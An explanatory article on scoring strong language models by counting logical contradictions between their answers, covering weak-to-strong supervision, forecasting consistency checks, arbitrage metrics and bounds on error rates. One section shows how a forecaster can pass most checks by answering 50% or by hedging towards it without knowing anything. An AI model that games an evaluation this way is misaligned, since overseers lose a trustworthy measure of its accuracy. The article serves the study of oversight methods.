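# Logical consistency violations as a measure of a strong model's accuracy

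## Why a strong model may have to be scored without labels

A logical consistency violation is a contradiction between a model's answers to related questions. A language model that answers yes to both "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 91 a composite number?" has made at least one mistake, and anyone can see this without factoring 91. Researchers count such contradictions, hoping to estimate a model's accuracy when they have no correct answers to compare its output with. How well the count tracks accuracy depends a good deal on the kind of contradiction and on which models are compared.

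To measure a model's accuracy, evaluators usually ask it questions with known answers and report the share it gets right. These known answers are called labels, and labels that are actually correct make up the ground truth. This method does not work when the ground truth is unavailable. A forecast about 2035 cannot be labeled until 2035. A chess engine that plays far better than any human assesses positions that no human can assess reliably, and a program of a million lines may be too long for any reviewer to judge.

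### A student, a supervisor and no answer key

Suppose a company wants a capable model to judge whether long programs do what the customer asked for. No employee can do this reliably, but the company has a smaller model that is right perhaps 70% of the time. The company has the smaller model grade several thousand programs, then fine-tunes the capable model on those grades, meaning it continues the model's training on these examples. This produces several versions of the capable model, saved at different points in training or trained with different settings. An engineer has to pick one, and the only grades available are the smaller model's.

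Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI built a laboratory version of this predicament in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A weak supervisor is a less capable model or person whose imperfect labels train a stronger model. In most of their experiments, the supervisor was a small language model fine-tuned on correct answers. It then answered a fresh set of questions, and its answers, including the wrong ones, became the weak labels used to fine-tune a larger model, the strong student. They also fine-tuned the larger model on the ground truth to get a performance ceiling. They scored each student by the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closed, from 0 (no better than the supervisor) to 1 (as good as the ceiling). As Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, the small model stands in for humans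 and the large one for future systems much smarter than the people who oversee them.

The choice between versions of a model matters even in ordinary fine-tuning, with no weak supervisor involved. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) followed 75 training runs and saved a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model, every 25 steps. The median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. With weak labels, the model can also get worse as training continues. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall within the first pass through the training data, apparently because it was learning the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), which studies a setting simple enough for proofs, finds a regime in which the student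 does well early on but its accuracy often falls later to the supervisor's level or below. In these cases the last version is not the best one, so the engineer would like a way to identify the best.

Agreement with the weak labels on questions held back from training is a poor measure of the student's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. A student that agrees with it on every question also gets 700 right, so it is no more accurate than the supervisor. A student that disagrees on 200 questions gets 900 right if the supervisor was wrong on all 200, but only 500 if the supervisor was right on all of them. Agreement is 80% in both cases. For questions with two possible answers, the student's accuracy equals the supervisor's, plus the share of questions where the student corrects the supervisor, minus the share where it replaces a correct answer with a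 wrong one. The agreement rate gives only the sum of those two shares, but accuracy depends on their difference.

Agreement with a weak supervisor still gives some information about the student. A student that agrees with a 70%-accurate supervisor no more often than chance has probably learned little. On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues used accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, because those labels would be available even when ground truth was not. To measure how much performance this lost, they also tried stopping at the step with the best ground-truth accuracy, which recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap.

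Research on this problem also uses the hidden true labels in other ways. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways of training the student, and a remote server that held the true labels returned a score for every submission. *Trust Functions* (2026) selects which weak labels to train on without using the true labels, but its experiments do use them to set how many weak labels to keep. This is reasonable, because researchers can't find out whether a method works without knowing the right answers, but the engineer has no true labels to score against.

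### Checks that need no answer key

Without labels, a model can still be tested on how its answers relate to each other. A consistency check is a set of related questions whose true answers must satisfy a known logical relation, whatever those answers are. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives several examples from forecasting. In a negation check, the model gives the probability that women will hold more than half the seats of the US Senate in 2035, and separately the probability that they will hold half or fewer. The two must add up to one. In a paraphrase check, the model must give the same answer to two wordings of one question, such as whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports by 2035. A monotonicity check uses quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever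 climbed Everest, which cannot be smaller in 2040 than in 2032.

The fourth kind draws on the other rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts the Democrats' and the Republicans' chances of winning the 2024 presidential election at 60% each. Only one party can win, so the figures cannot both be right.

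In each case the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the Senate or bananas. If the model's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not reveal which. This inference holds only if the true answers must satisfy the relation, and a check that meets this condition is called sound. A check can easily fail this condition. For example, one wording of the banana question has the share falling "by 2035" and the other "before 2035", so a fall during 2035 could arguably count under the first wording but not the second.

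The idea is older than language models. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and for many programs no practical one exists. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) discusses a program that finds the shortest route between two points of a network. On a large network its answer is hard to confirm, since the tester would have to rule out every shorter route. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped and compare the two distances. The tester can also split the returned route at an intermediate point and check that the shortest distances for the two parts add up to the original distance. Chen and colleagues wrote a short program with a deliberate bug. For one pair of points it returned a distance of 34, which does not look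 wrong on its own, but both kinds of rerun expose the error.

They also noted that the first test fails in a network with one-way connections. The trip back may actually be longer there, so a mismatch does not prove an error, and the test does not meet the soundness condition.

Testers tended to set aside tests that a program passed as uninformative. Chen and colleagues proposed instead to assume that the program still has errors despite its apparently correct output, and to build the next test from the last one. They also discussed program checkers, a related technique that verifies a program's output while the program runs. They wrote that a checker's rejection shows that an output is wrong, but its acceptance does not show that the output is right.

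Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. Earlier work had mostly applied such tests to machine learning where correct answers were difficult but possible to obtain, and they extended the tests to cases where no human knows the correct answer. Their general rule is that whenever inputs satisfy a relation P, which people can verify, the unknown true answers must satisfy a relation Q. The evaluator then searches for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's outputs violate Q.

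Fluri and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. People can see that it wins games, but they cannot tell whether its evaluation of a particular position is right. They do know that when a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who should win. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's evaluations across the rotated and reflected versions, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Most evaluations barely changed, but for about 180 positions (0.09%) they differed by more than 0.5, so the engine had badly misjudged at least one version of the board. The researchers applied the same logic to bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, the model refused bail but granted it when they made the defendant's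 criminal record worse.

### Finding mistakes and scoring models

A tester who finds one of those 180 positions has learned something certain about it, however strong the engine is overall. Consistency checks need only be sound if the goal is to find individual mistakes. Each violation is a bug that someone can study or repair. Missing most of the bugs is a drawback, but the ones the checks catch are still real.

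An engineer with several versions of a student model wants a number that ranks them by accuracy. The natural candidate is the violation rate, the share of consistency checks on which a model's answers break the required relation. Soundness is not enough for this purpose. Versions with fewer violations must also have fewer errors, at least most of the time, and logic does not guarantee this.

Fluri and colleagues tested a second superhuman chess engine, Stockfish, and concluded that differences in consistency between engines of different designs need not match differences in playing strength. GPT-3.5-turbo contradicted itself much less on the bail task than on forecasting questions. The researchers attributed this to the small number of facts in each case, which makes a simple rule easy to apply, but a simple rule gives consistent decisions even if it is a bad rule.

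A small example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes the difficulty exact, though the paper uses it for a related purpose, to show that unlabelled data cannot always settle which supervisor a student should learn from. Each question consists of three numbers, u, z and v, each either +1 or −1. Two students have learned from different supervisors. The first answers 2u + z and the second answers −2u + z. The truth is either ½u + v or its exact negative, and no observation without labels can distinguish the two. If the truth is ½u + v, the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between answer and truth, is 4.25 for the first student and 8.25 for the second. If the truth is the negative, the two errors are swapped.

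A consistency check is easy to add. Reversing the signs of u, z and v reverses the true answer under either possibility, so a sound check would require opposite answers to opposite questions. Both students pass this check every time, so it can't show which of them is better. Li and Cai's results cover learners whose output depends linearly on the training labels, which excludes the usual fine-tuning of a language model. The example therefore shows that a consistency check can fail to separate a better model from a worse one, but not how often this happens. Anyone who wants to rank models by their violations needs evidence that the ranking works, and that evidence has to come from cases where the ground truth is available.

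Several groups have wanted to rank models by their consistency. Burns and colleagues listed consistency among the properties of a good student that one might measure without ground truth, but left the testing to future work. Paleka and colleagues were interested because a forecaster's answers about 2028 cannot be scored until 2028, while its contradictions can be found the same day. To justify using contradictions as a score, they compared them with Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were already known. A Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.

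One recipe found by Wen and colleagues' agents goes further and trains the student using a consistency score. The student judges which of two replies is better. The recipe makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards the changes that make its verdicts both confident and reversed when the two replies swap places. This step uses no labels. The full recipe recovered 0.93 of the performance gap, but it also uses the weak labels, a separate probe of the student's internal activations and a combination of 16 training runs, so the figure does not show how much the consistency score contributed.

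The usual way to check whether violations and accuracy go together is to compute the correlation coefficient, r, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The quantities could be the violation rate and the accuracy of each model in a group. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 a straight line doesn't help predict one quantity from the other. A violation rate that worked well as a score would have an r close to −1 with accuracy, or close to 1 with a measure of error such as the Brier score.

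The coefficient r depends on the group of models used to compute it. In a group that runs from small, poor models to large, good ones, r can be high just because general ability may raise accuracy and reduce contradictions together. Versions of a single student are much closer in ability, and choosing between them can be hard even with labels. On their mathematics tasks, Chang and colleagues selected checkpoints by accuracy on roughly 300 labelled examples and gained 0.01 percentage points over keeping the final checkpoint (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). A rule that needs no labels, choosing the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the most common answer across all checkpoints, gained 0.15 points (−0.08 to 0.37). Neither gain is distinguishable from zero. So a violation rate that separates a small model from one fifty times its size could easily fail to separate two checkpoints from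 the same run.

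## How negation, paraphrase, monotonicity and probability checks are built and scored

A violation rate depends on the evaluator's choices, such as which questions to combine and how large a gap between answers counts as a contradiction. Two evaluators who choose differently can get very different rates from the same model.

Fluri and colleagues write their general rule, in which a relation P among questions guarantees a relation Q among the true answers, as

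P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The questions are x₁, …, xₙ and their true answers are y₁, …, yₙ. In a negation check, P is "x₂ asks whether the event in x₁ will fail to happen" and Q is "y₁ + y₂ = 1". The evaluator substitutes the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) for the true ones in Q and checks whether Q still holds. The same form applies to chess. When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who should win, so an engine's evaluations before and after the move must match.

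A forecasting question eventually resolves to 0 or 1, but a good forecast made today may be 0.3. Paleka and colleagues therefore require Q to hold both for every possible combination of outcomes and for the probabilities a correct model of the world would give. The negation relation meets both requirements, since 1 + 0 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

### The four kinds of check and their first measures

Fluri and colleagues put together 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants, some from an existing collection and some new. They gave each kind of check a violation measure from 0, when the relation holds, to 1.

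The negation check uses 175 questions from Autocast, a public set of forecasting questions, each paired with its opposite. In one pair, the first question is whether anyone who has been in cryopreservation for more than a year will be revived before 2200, and the second is whether no such person will be. The score is how far the model's two probabilities are from summing to one, |f(A) + f(not A) − 1|, so a model that answers 0.3 and 0.5 scores 0.2.

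The paraphrase check used four wordings of each of 104 questions, three of them written by GPT-4. The four forecasts should be equal, and the score is the highest minus the lowest. Adding wordings can raise this score but never lower it, so a violation rate from sets of four is not comparable with a rate from pairs.

A monotonicity check uses predictions of a quantity rather than a probability. For example, the model predicts the men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and the predictions must never rise. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the predictions and the order they should have. ρ is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Because ρ uses only the order, the score doesn't depend on the size of a mistake. Suppose the first four predictions fall steadily from 9.58 seconds. Whether the prediction for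 2040 is 9.59 or 12, ρ is 0 and the score is 0.5. If the only mistake is swapping two neighbouring years, the score is 0.05.

The last kind of check tests whether answers follow Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. One set of four questions asks for the probability that the Republicans win the 2024 presidential election, the probability that they win the popular vote, and the probability of each given the other. The measure of inconsistency is the square root of the difference between the two products.

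Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if its measure exceeded 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 52.6% of the negation checks and GPT-4 on 10.9%. On Bayes' rule the figures were 68.6% and 58.8%. The Bayes' rule check is probably harder, but the square root in its measure also contributes to the higher rates. If the two products it compares are 0.35 and 0.30, they differ by only 0.05, but the measure is 0.22 and the violation counts as strong. A negation pair that misses by 0.05 scores only 0.05. The 0.2 threshold therefore marks a different degree of contradiction for each of the four measures.

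### Ten checks on probabilities

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, all on yes-or-no questions. In the table, A, B and C are events and f gives the forecaster's probability.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | f(A) + f(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase (A and B are the same event) | f(A) = f(B) |
| Consequence (A implies B) | f(A) ≤ f(B) |
| AndOr | f(A) + f(B) = f(A or B) + f(A and B) |
| And | max(f(A) + f(B) − 1, 0) ≤ f(A and B) ≤ min(f(A), f(B)) |
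| Or | max(f(A), f(B)) ≤ f(A or B) ≤ min(1, f(A) + f(B)) |
| But | f(A or B) = f(A) + f(B but not A) |
| Cond | f(A) × f(B given A) = f(A and B) |
| CondCond | f(A) × f(B given A) × f(C given A and B) = f(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | f(A) = f(A given B) × f(B) + f(A given not B) × (1 − f(B)) |

Some conditions require an exact value, while others allow a range. If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.6, the And check accepts any probability from 0.3 to 0.6 for both happening, because the two probabilities don't determine how much the events overlap. The Consequence check also uses an inequality, and it serves as the monotonicity check. A candidate who wins by at least five points also wins by at least one, so the model should not give the five-point win a higher probability than the one-point win.

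ExpEvidence, short for expected evidence, uses four questions. In one example, the first two are whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and whether the Democrats will win the House in 2026. The other two repeat the revenue question, once assuming the Democrats win the House and once assuming they don't. The unconditional revenue forecast must equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each election result.

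Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) apply the same ideas with fewer kinds of check in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*: complements, partitions and nested chains. A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, so their probabilities must add up to one. A nested chain extends the election example to several margins. They square the amount by which complements and partitions miss the required sum, but use the unsquared size of the violation for chains.

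### Scoring a contradiction as a guaranteed profit

Most of the measures Fluri and colleagues use are linear. Paleka and colleagues object that a linear measure can give very different negation errors the same score. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to not A misses by 0.1, and so does one who gives 0.89 and 0.01. But the second forecaster's answers imply chances of 11% and 1% for not A, an elevenfold difference. Paleka and colleagues also wanted a common unit so that scores from different checks could be added.

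Their solution treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and sets each price in dollars equal to the probability he gives the event. If tickets on A cost 50 cents and tickets on not A cost 60 cents, a trader can sell him one of each for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 10 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it is possible only when the prices break the rules of probability.

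The metric calculates the trader's profit using a logarithmic market maker, a bookmaker whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. If the prices stayed fixed, the trader could repeat the bet forever, so a discrepancy of one cent would earn as much as a discrepancy of fifty. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. A negative amount is a loss.

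Take the forecasts 0.5 for A and 0.6 for not A. The trader moves the price of A to some new value p and the price of not A to 1 − p, so that the new prices are consistent. If A happens, the trader's total profit on the two markets is

ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4),

where 0.4 is the chance of A implied by a price of 0.6 for not A. If A does not happen, the profit is

ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6).

A higher p increases the first amount and reduces the second. The trader wants the largest profit that is safe in both cases, and this comes where the two amounts are equal, at p ≈ 0.449. There the trader earns about 0.010 whether or not A happens. This guaranteed profit is the arbitrage metric V. For negation the calculation reduces to one formula:

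V = −2 ln( √[f(A) × (1 − f(not A))] + √[(1 − f(A)) × f(not A)] )

For 0.5 and 0.6 the two square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548. They add up to 0.995, which gives V ≈ 0.010. For 0.89 and 0.01 they are √0.8811 ≈ 0.939 and √0.0011 ≈ 0.033, which add up to 0.972 and give V ≈ 0.057. The second pair now scores almost six times as high as the first.

The other checks follow the same procedure. The trader picks the new prices that maximize its worst-case profit across every combination of outcomes that logic allows. If the model forecasts B given A and A never happens, the bet on that question is void and earns nothing. Paleka and colleagues derive exact formulas for negation, paraphrase and Cond. The formulas for the remaining checks are too unwieldy, so a program adjusts the prices step by step, keeping the profit equal across all outcomes, until the profit can't be increased further.

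### Where a mismatch becomes a violation

A real forecaster never satisfies these equations exactly. To get a violation rate, Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01. They acknowledge that any such threshold has to be picked by hand, and they chose this one to match a forecaster whose probabilities of the Republicans and the Democrats winning the presidency add up to 110%.

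The profit grows roughly with the square of the gap near 0.5, so the pair 0.5 and 0.51 scores about 0.0001, a hundredth of the score for 0.5 and 0.6. The tolerance is much smaller near 0 and 1, where the pair 0.99 and 0.04 fails although its sum is only 1.03. A forecaster who gives probability 1 to both an event and its negation has an infinite score, so a few overconfident contradictions can dominate an average. The share of failed checks avoids this problem because each failure counts once.

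Their other measure, the frequentist metric, starts from sampling error. Suppose a forecaster simulates the future n times and reports the fraction of runs in which each event occurs. Its probabilities for A and not A will not add up to exactly one if it uses separate runs for each question, because each fraction carries random error with variance p(1 − p)/n. The metric asks how large the observed gap is compared with this error. For negation it is

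v = |f(A) + f(not A) − 1| / √( f(A)(1 − f(A)) + f(not A)(1 − f(not A)) + 0.001 ).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecasts are 0 or 1. A check fails when v exceeds 0.129. At this threshold, a forecaster who runs 400 simulations per question would wrongly fail about 1% of the time. Paleka and colleagues assumed 400 simulations to bring the test close to the arbitrage threshold. They did not measure how noisy each model is.

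The two metrics, with values worked out from the formulas, compare as follows on negation pairs:

| f(A) and f(not A) | Linear gap | Arbitrage metric (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist metric (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.99 and 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.135 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
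| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.022 | 1.880 |

They fail the same pairs but differ in how much worse they score one failure than another. The choice of threshold has more effect on the failure rate. For probabilities around 0.5, a negation pair fails the arbitrage test at a gap of about 0.1, while Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong only above 0.2. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks by the arbitrage test. GPT-4 failed 10.9% under the looser rule, but this does not show that the older model was more consistent, because both the thresholds and the questions differed.

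The rate also depends on how the evaluator looks for violations. When Fluri and colleagues gave the chess engine Leela four times the search effort of their main test, its evaluations of equivalent boards still differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of random positions. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines positions and keeps those with the largest inconsistencies. Over three runs with the same engine settings, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.5%. A search like this is good for finding mistakes, but its rate is a poor guide to how often they occur in ordinary positions.

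### From a base question to a scored check

Each check starts from one or more base questions. Paleka and colleagues collected over 500 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, of which 242 passed their quality filter. They also had a language model write 2,621 from news articles, and used 1,000 of these. News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions drawn from them tend to have the answer yes. To counter this, the model changed the names or places in a question. For example, it turned a question about Tesla upgrading the software of 1.5 million vehicles in China into one about Ford in the United States. Another set of questions came from a list of topics and had resolution dates up to 2028.

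Each base question has a title and a longer text specifying what would count as a yes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the variants, such as the negation of question A or a single question asking whether both A and B will happen. Each variant has to include every condition from the originals, because the forecaster sees it without them. The researchers didn't just paste the two originals together under the heading "both of the following" because they worried that an odd format would change how models answer.

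Combining arbitrary questions produces nonsense, such as a question about SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production by 2040. For checks that need more than one base question, a language model rated 2,000 candidate combinations by how sensible they were, and the researchers kept the 200 best for each check.

Another call to a language model then verifies that the variants stand in the required relation. The instructions for Consequence include an example of a pair that the verifier should reject. The first question asks whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second asks whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. A yes to the first would imply a yes to the second if the world's population stayed at about 8 billion, but nobody knows yet what it will be in 2050.

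The evaluator then asks the forecaster each question in a separate query, because a forecaster that saw A and not A together could answer the second by subtracting the first from one, which would test little besides its arithmetic. In one version the prompt asks directly for a number between 0 and 1, and in another the model reasons first and a smaller model extracts the number from its response. The scoring program then computes the violation from the set of probabilities. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each of the ten checks. Paleka and colleagues needed the questions' outcomes only for the comparison with Brier scores.

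### Variants that do not mean what they should

The verifier can also be wrong. The instructions for Consequence give as a valid example that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet, but a computer on a closed office network can receive emails without being online. The title of one sample question from Metaculus asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, while the question's detailed criteria count any landing up to the end of 2030. A forecaster could reasonably give different probabilities to a variant that follows the title and one that follows the criteria.

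Checking paraphrases by hand helps but doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues did this and warned that some of their paraphrases could still describe different events. Among their published examples, one wording refers to armed conflict between the United States and China leading to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and another refers to it causing "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties often include the wounded, so a forecaster who gives the second wording a higher probability may have read it correctly.

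Unsound checks matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of an evaluator's variants are faulty. A careful forecaster that answers them all as written could have a violation rate as high as 5% without ever contradicting itself. These variants would hardly affect the score of a model that fails half of all checks, but they could account for most of the failures of a model that fails 6%.

The checks may also understate a model's inconsistency if that model wrote the questions. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on some question sets that GPT-4 had written, and they note that a model may do better on text like its own. They treat a violation on these questions as genuine, but say a pass may overstate the model's consistency. Paleka and colleagues likewise used GPT-4o both to write variants and as one of the forecasters, whereas Yuan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write the variants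 for a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

### Answers that vary from one run to the next

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but OpenAI's models varied a little even at temperature zero. Fluri and colleagues asked each question three or six times, depending on the temperature, and used the median answer.

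They also ran a control, for the paraphrase check only, to see how much of the inconsistency came from randomness. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same wording of a question four times, instead of four different wordings, and scored the answers as if they were paraphrases. Strong violations appeared in 6% of these sets, compared with about 30% when the wordings differed, so randomness accounts for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations.

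Rounding also adds a little inconsistency. Both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 tended to answer in multiples of 5%, which can create a gap of up to 0.05 where none would otherwise exist. This is harmless in the middle of the scale, where answers of 0.5 and 0.55 score only 0.0025 on the arbitrage metric. At the end of the scale, a model that answers 1 and 0.05 scores 0.051 and fails.

The score also depends on whether the evaluator averages repeated answers before or after checking consistency. Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 to a question, each half of the time, and does the same for its negation. Both average answers are 0.5, so they sum to 1 and are consistent. But if the evaluator takes one answer to each question, the sum differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, use this example to distinguish whether a model's typical answers contradict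 each other from whether a user who asks once will get a contradiction.

### Misreading "not"

When Fluri and colleagues read GPT-3.5-turbo's responses, they found that many of its negation failures were simple mistakes. The model sometimes overlooked the word "not" or took the question to be about the opposite event. In other cases it reasoned correctly about the negated question but then gave the probability of the original event. A model that makes this mistake might answer 0.9 to both questions when the consistent second answer is 0.1, an error of 0.8. If its probability for the event is 0.5, the check does not detect the mistake. GPT-4 handled negation correctly on these questions.

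Such a violation still contains a wrong answer, so the check is sound. But the error comes from misreading a sentence, and a negation score that consists mostly of such errors may be a poor measure of how well the model forecasts. An evaluator can find out how much of the inconsistency comes from the negating word by stating the opposite without it.

Imel and Qi ran such a test on three small, freely downloadable models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. They invented 24 situations with two possible outcomes, such as a sealed box containing one token that is either red or blue. The model plays a participant who starts with some probability, sees the probabilities reported by four peers, and gives an updated one. In the main test, one version of the request asks about "red" and the other asks about "blue", with every probability p replaced by 1 − p. Both versions carry the same information,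 so consistent answers must add up to one. A separate test uses "not red" in place of "blue", and another control rewords each sentence without changing its meaning.

The models contradicted themselves even without the word "not", so difficulty with negation can't fully explain the contradictions. The gap between the red and blue versions was two to ten times as large as the change caused by rewording. In half of the requests, the model also saw an audit record that stated the correct outcome. Contradictions remained in these requests, although 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs were exactly consistent. Replacing "blue" with "not red" made the gap larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma.

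These models are small and their task is unusual, in that much of the request consists of other people's numbers, so the gaps may be a different size for a large model answering plain forecasting questions. The method still applies there, but only when the two outcomes cover every possibility. "Red" and "blue" do, because the request states that the token is one or the other, but "the Democrats win" and "the Republicans win" don't, since a third candidate could win.

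Imel and Qi also show that averaging can hide contradictions. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, Qwen's two answers added up to 1.19 on average, an excess of 0.19. The average absolute gap was larger, 0.33, because some pairs added up to more than one and others to less. On claims the fact-checkers had refuted, the average excess was only 0.02, while the average absolute gap was 0.29. Averaging the signed gaps would therefore make the model look almost consistent on those claims.

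### Passing without knowing anything

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. The same answers also satisfy Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, so they pass seven of the ten checks. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, the same as guessing at even odds.

The other three checks, But, Cond and CondCond, catch a model that answers 0.5 to every question. The But check requires the probability of "A or B" to equal the sum of two probabilities, but here the sum is 1 and the model's answer is 0.5. Cond requires 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5, and the arbitrage metric scores this violation at 0.069, well above the threshold. CondCond fails by a wider margin. The partitions used by Yuan and colleagues would also catch the model, since three outcomes at 0.5 each add up to 1.5. A model that answers yes to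 every yes-or-no question is easier to detect because it fails every negation check, though it passes every paraphrase check.

A forecaster can improve its consistency score by moving its forecasts only part of the way towards 50%. Suppose it gives an event a probability of 0.89 and the event's negation 0.01, then moves both forecasts halfway towards 0.5, to 0.695 and 0.255. The linear gap halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, but the arbitrage metric drops from 0.057 to 0.003, and the pair now passes even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the event. An evaluator who compares two models on negation or paraphrase alone may therefore favour the one that hedges more.

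## What a violation rate proves about a model's error rate

If the checks are sound, the true answers contain no contradictions, so correcting all of a model's errors would make its answers consistent. The smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the whole set consistent is therefore a lower bound on the number of errors, and an evaluator can calculate it without labels. The actual number may be higher because some errors contradict nothing, and the evaluator cannot tell from the answers alone how many of these there are.

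### Negation pairs

Take a yes-or-no question and its negation. One of the true answers is yes and the other is no. A model that gives the same answer to both has made exactly one error, and a model that gives different answers has made either none or two. Suppose an evaluator tests N such pairs. Let v be the violation rate and c the share of pairs in which the model gets both questions wrong. The violations contain vN errors and the doubly wrong pairs contain 2cN, out of 2N answers, so the error rate e is

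e = (vN + 2cN) / 2N = v/2 + c

The term v/2 counts inconsistent errors, which are wrong answers that change between versions of a question. The term c counts consistent errors, which the model repeats coherently in every version. The evaluator can measure v but not c.

Suppose model A contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs and is wrong on both sides of another 5%. Half the answers in the contradictory pairs are wrong, so its error rate is 5% + 5% = 10%. Model B contradicts itself on only 4% of the pairs but is wrong on both sides of another 12%, so its error rate is 2% + 12% = 14%. An evaluator who sees only the violation rates would choose model B, although it is less accurate.

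This happens whenever the more consistent model's c is larger by more than half the gap between the violation rates. For models A and B, half the gap is 3 points and c differs by 7. If two checkpoints of one student have violation rates of 5% and 4%, the order reverses when the second checkpoint's c is more than half a point higher.

Because c can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 − v, the error rate can lie anywhere from v/2 to 1 − v/2. A violation rate of 10% is compatible with any error rate from 5% to 95%. Only a violation rate of 100% determines the error rate, which is then exactly 50%, as with a model that answers yes to everything.

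The lower bound applies to the average error rate over the original and negated versions of the questions. A model with a violation rate of 20% could still answer every original question correctly, if every violation came from a wrong answer to the negated version. The misreadings of "not" that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in GPT-3.5-turbo are roughly this type of error.

Faulty checks weaken the bound further. If a share u of the pairs are not true negations, the evaluator can only be sure that v − u of the pairs contain an error, and the bound drops to (v − u)/2. Yuan and colleagues had a language model screen their generated questions, then reviewed 50 of the approved negation pairs by hand. They found no faulty pairs, but calculated with 95% confidence that up to 5.8% of all approved pairs could still be faulty. At that confidence, a 4% violation rate on such questions doesn't prove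 that a model made any error. Fluri and colleagues point out that evaluators could accept less reliable checks to find more possible mistakes, and have a person review each one. Violations that nobody has reviewed would not raise the lower bound.

### Several wordings of one question

Two paraphrases of a yes-or-no question have the same true answer, so a model that answers them differently is wrong on exactly one, and e = v/2 + c holds again. With many wordings, we can say more about c.

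Suppose that for question i the model gives a wrong answer to a fraction eᵢ of all possible wordings. If the evaluator draws two wordings at random, the model is wrong on the first and right on the second with probability eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), and the reverse is equally likely. The chance of a disagreement on that question is 2eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). To average this over all questions, let e be the mean of the eᵢ and Var their variance. The mean of eᵢ² is e² + Var, which gives

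expected disagreement = 2[e(1 − e) − Var]

Three models with the same error rate of 20% can then have very different violation rates:

| Where the 20% error comes from | Var | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 20% of the wordings of every question | 0 | 32% |
| Wrong on half the wordings of 40% of the questions, never wrong on the rest | 0.06 | 20% |
| Wrong on every wording of 20% of the questions, never wrong on the rest | 0.16 | 0% |

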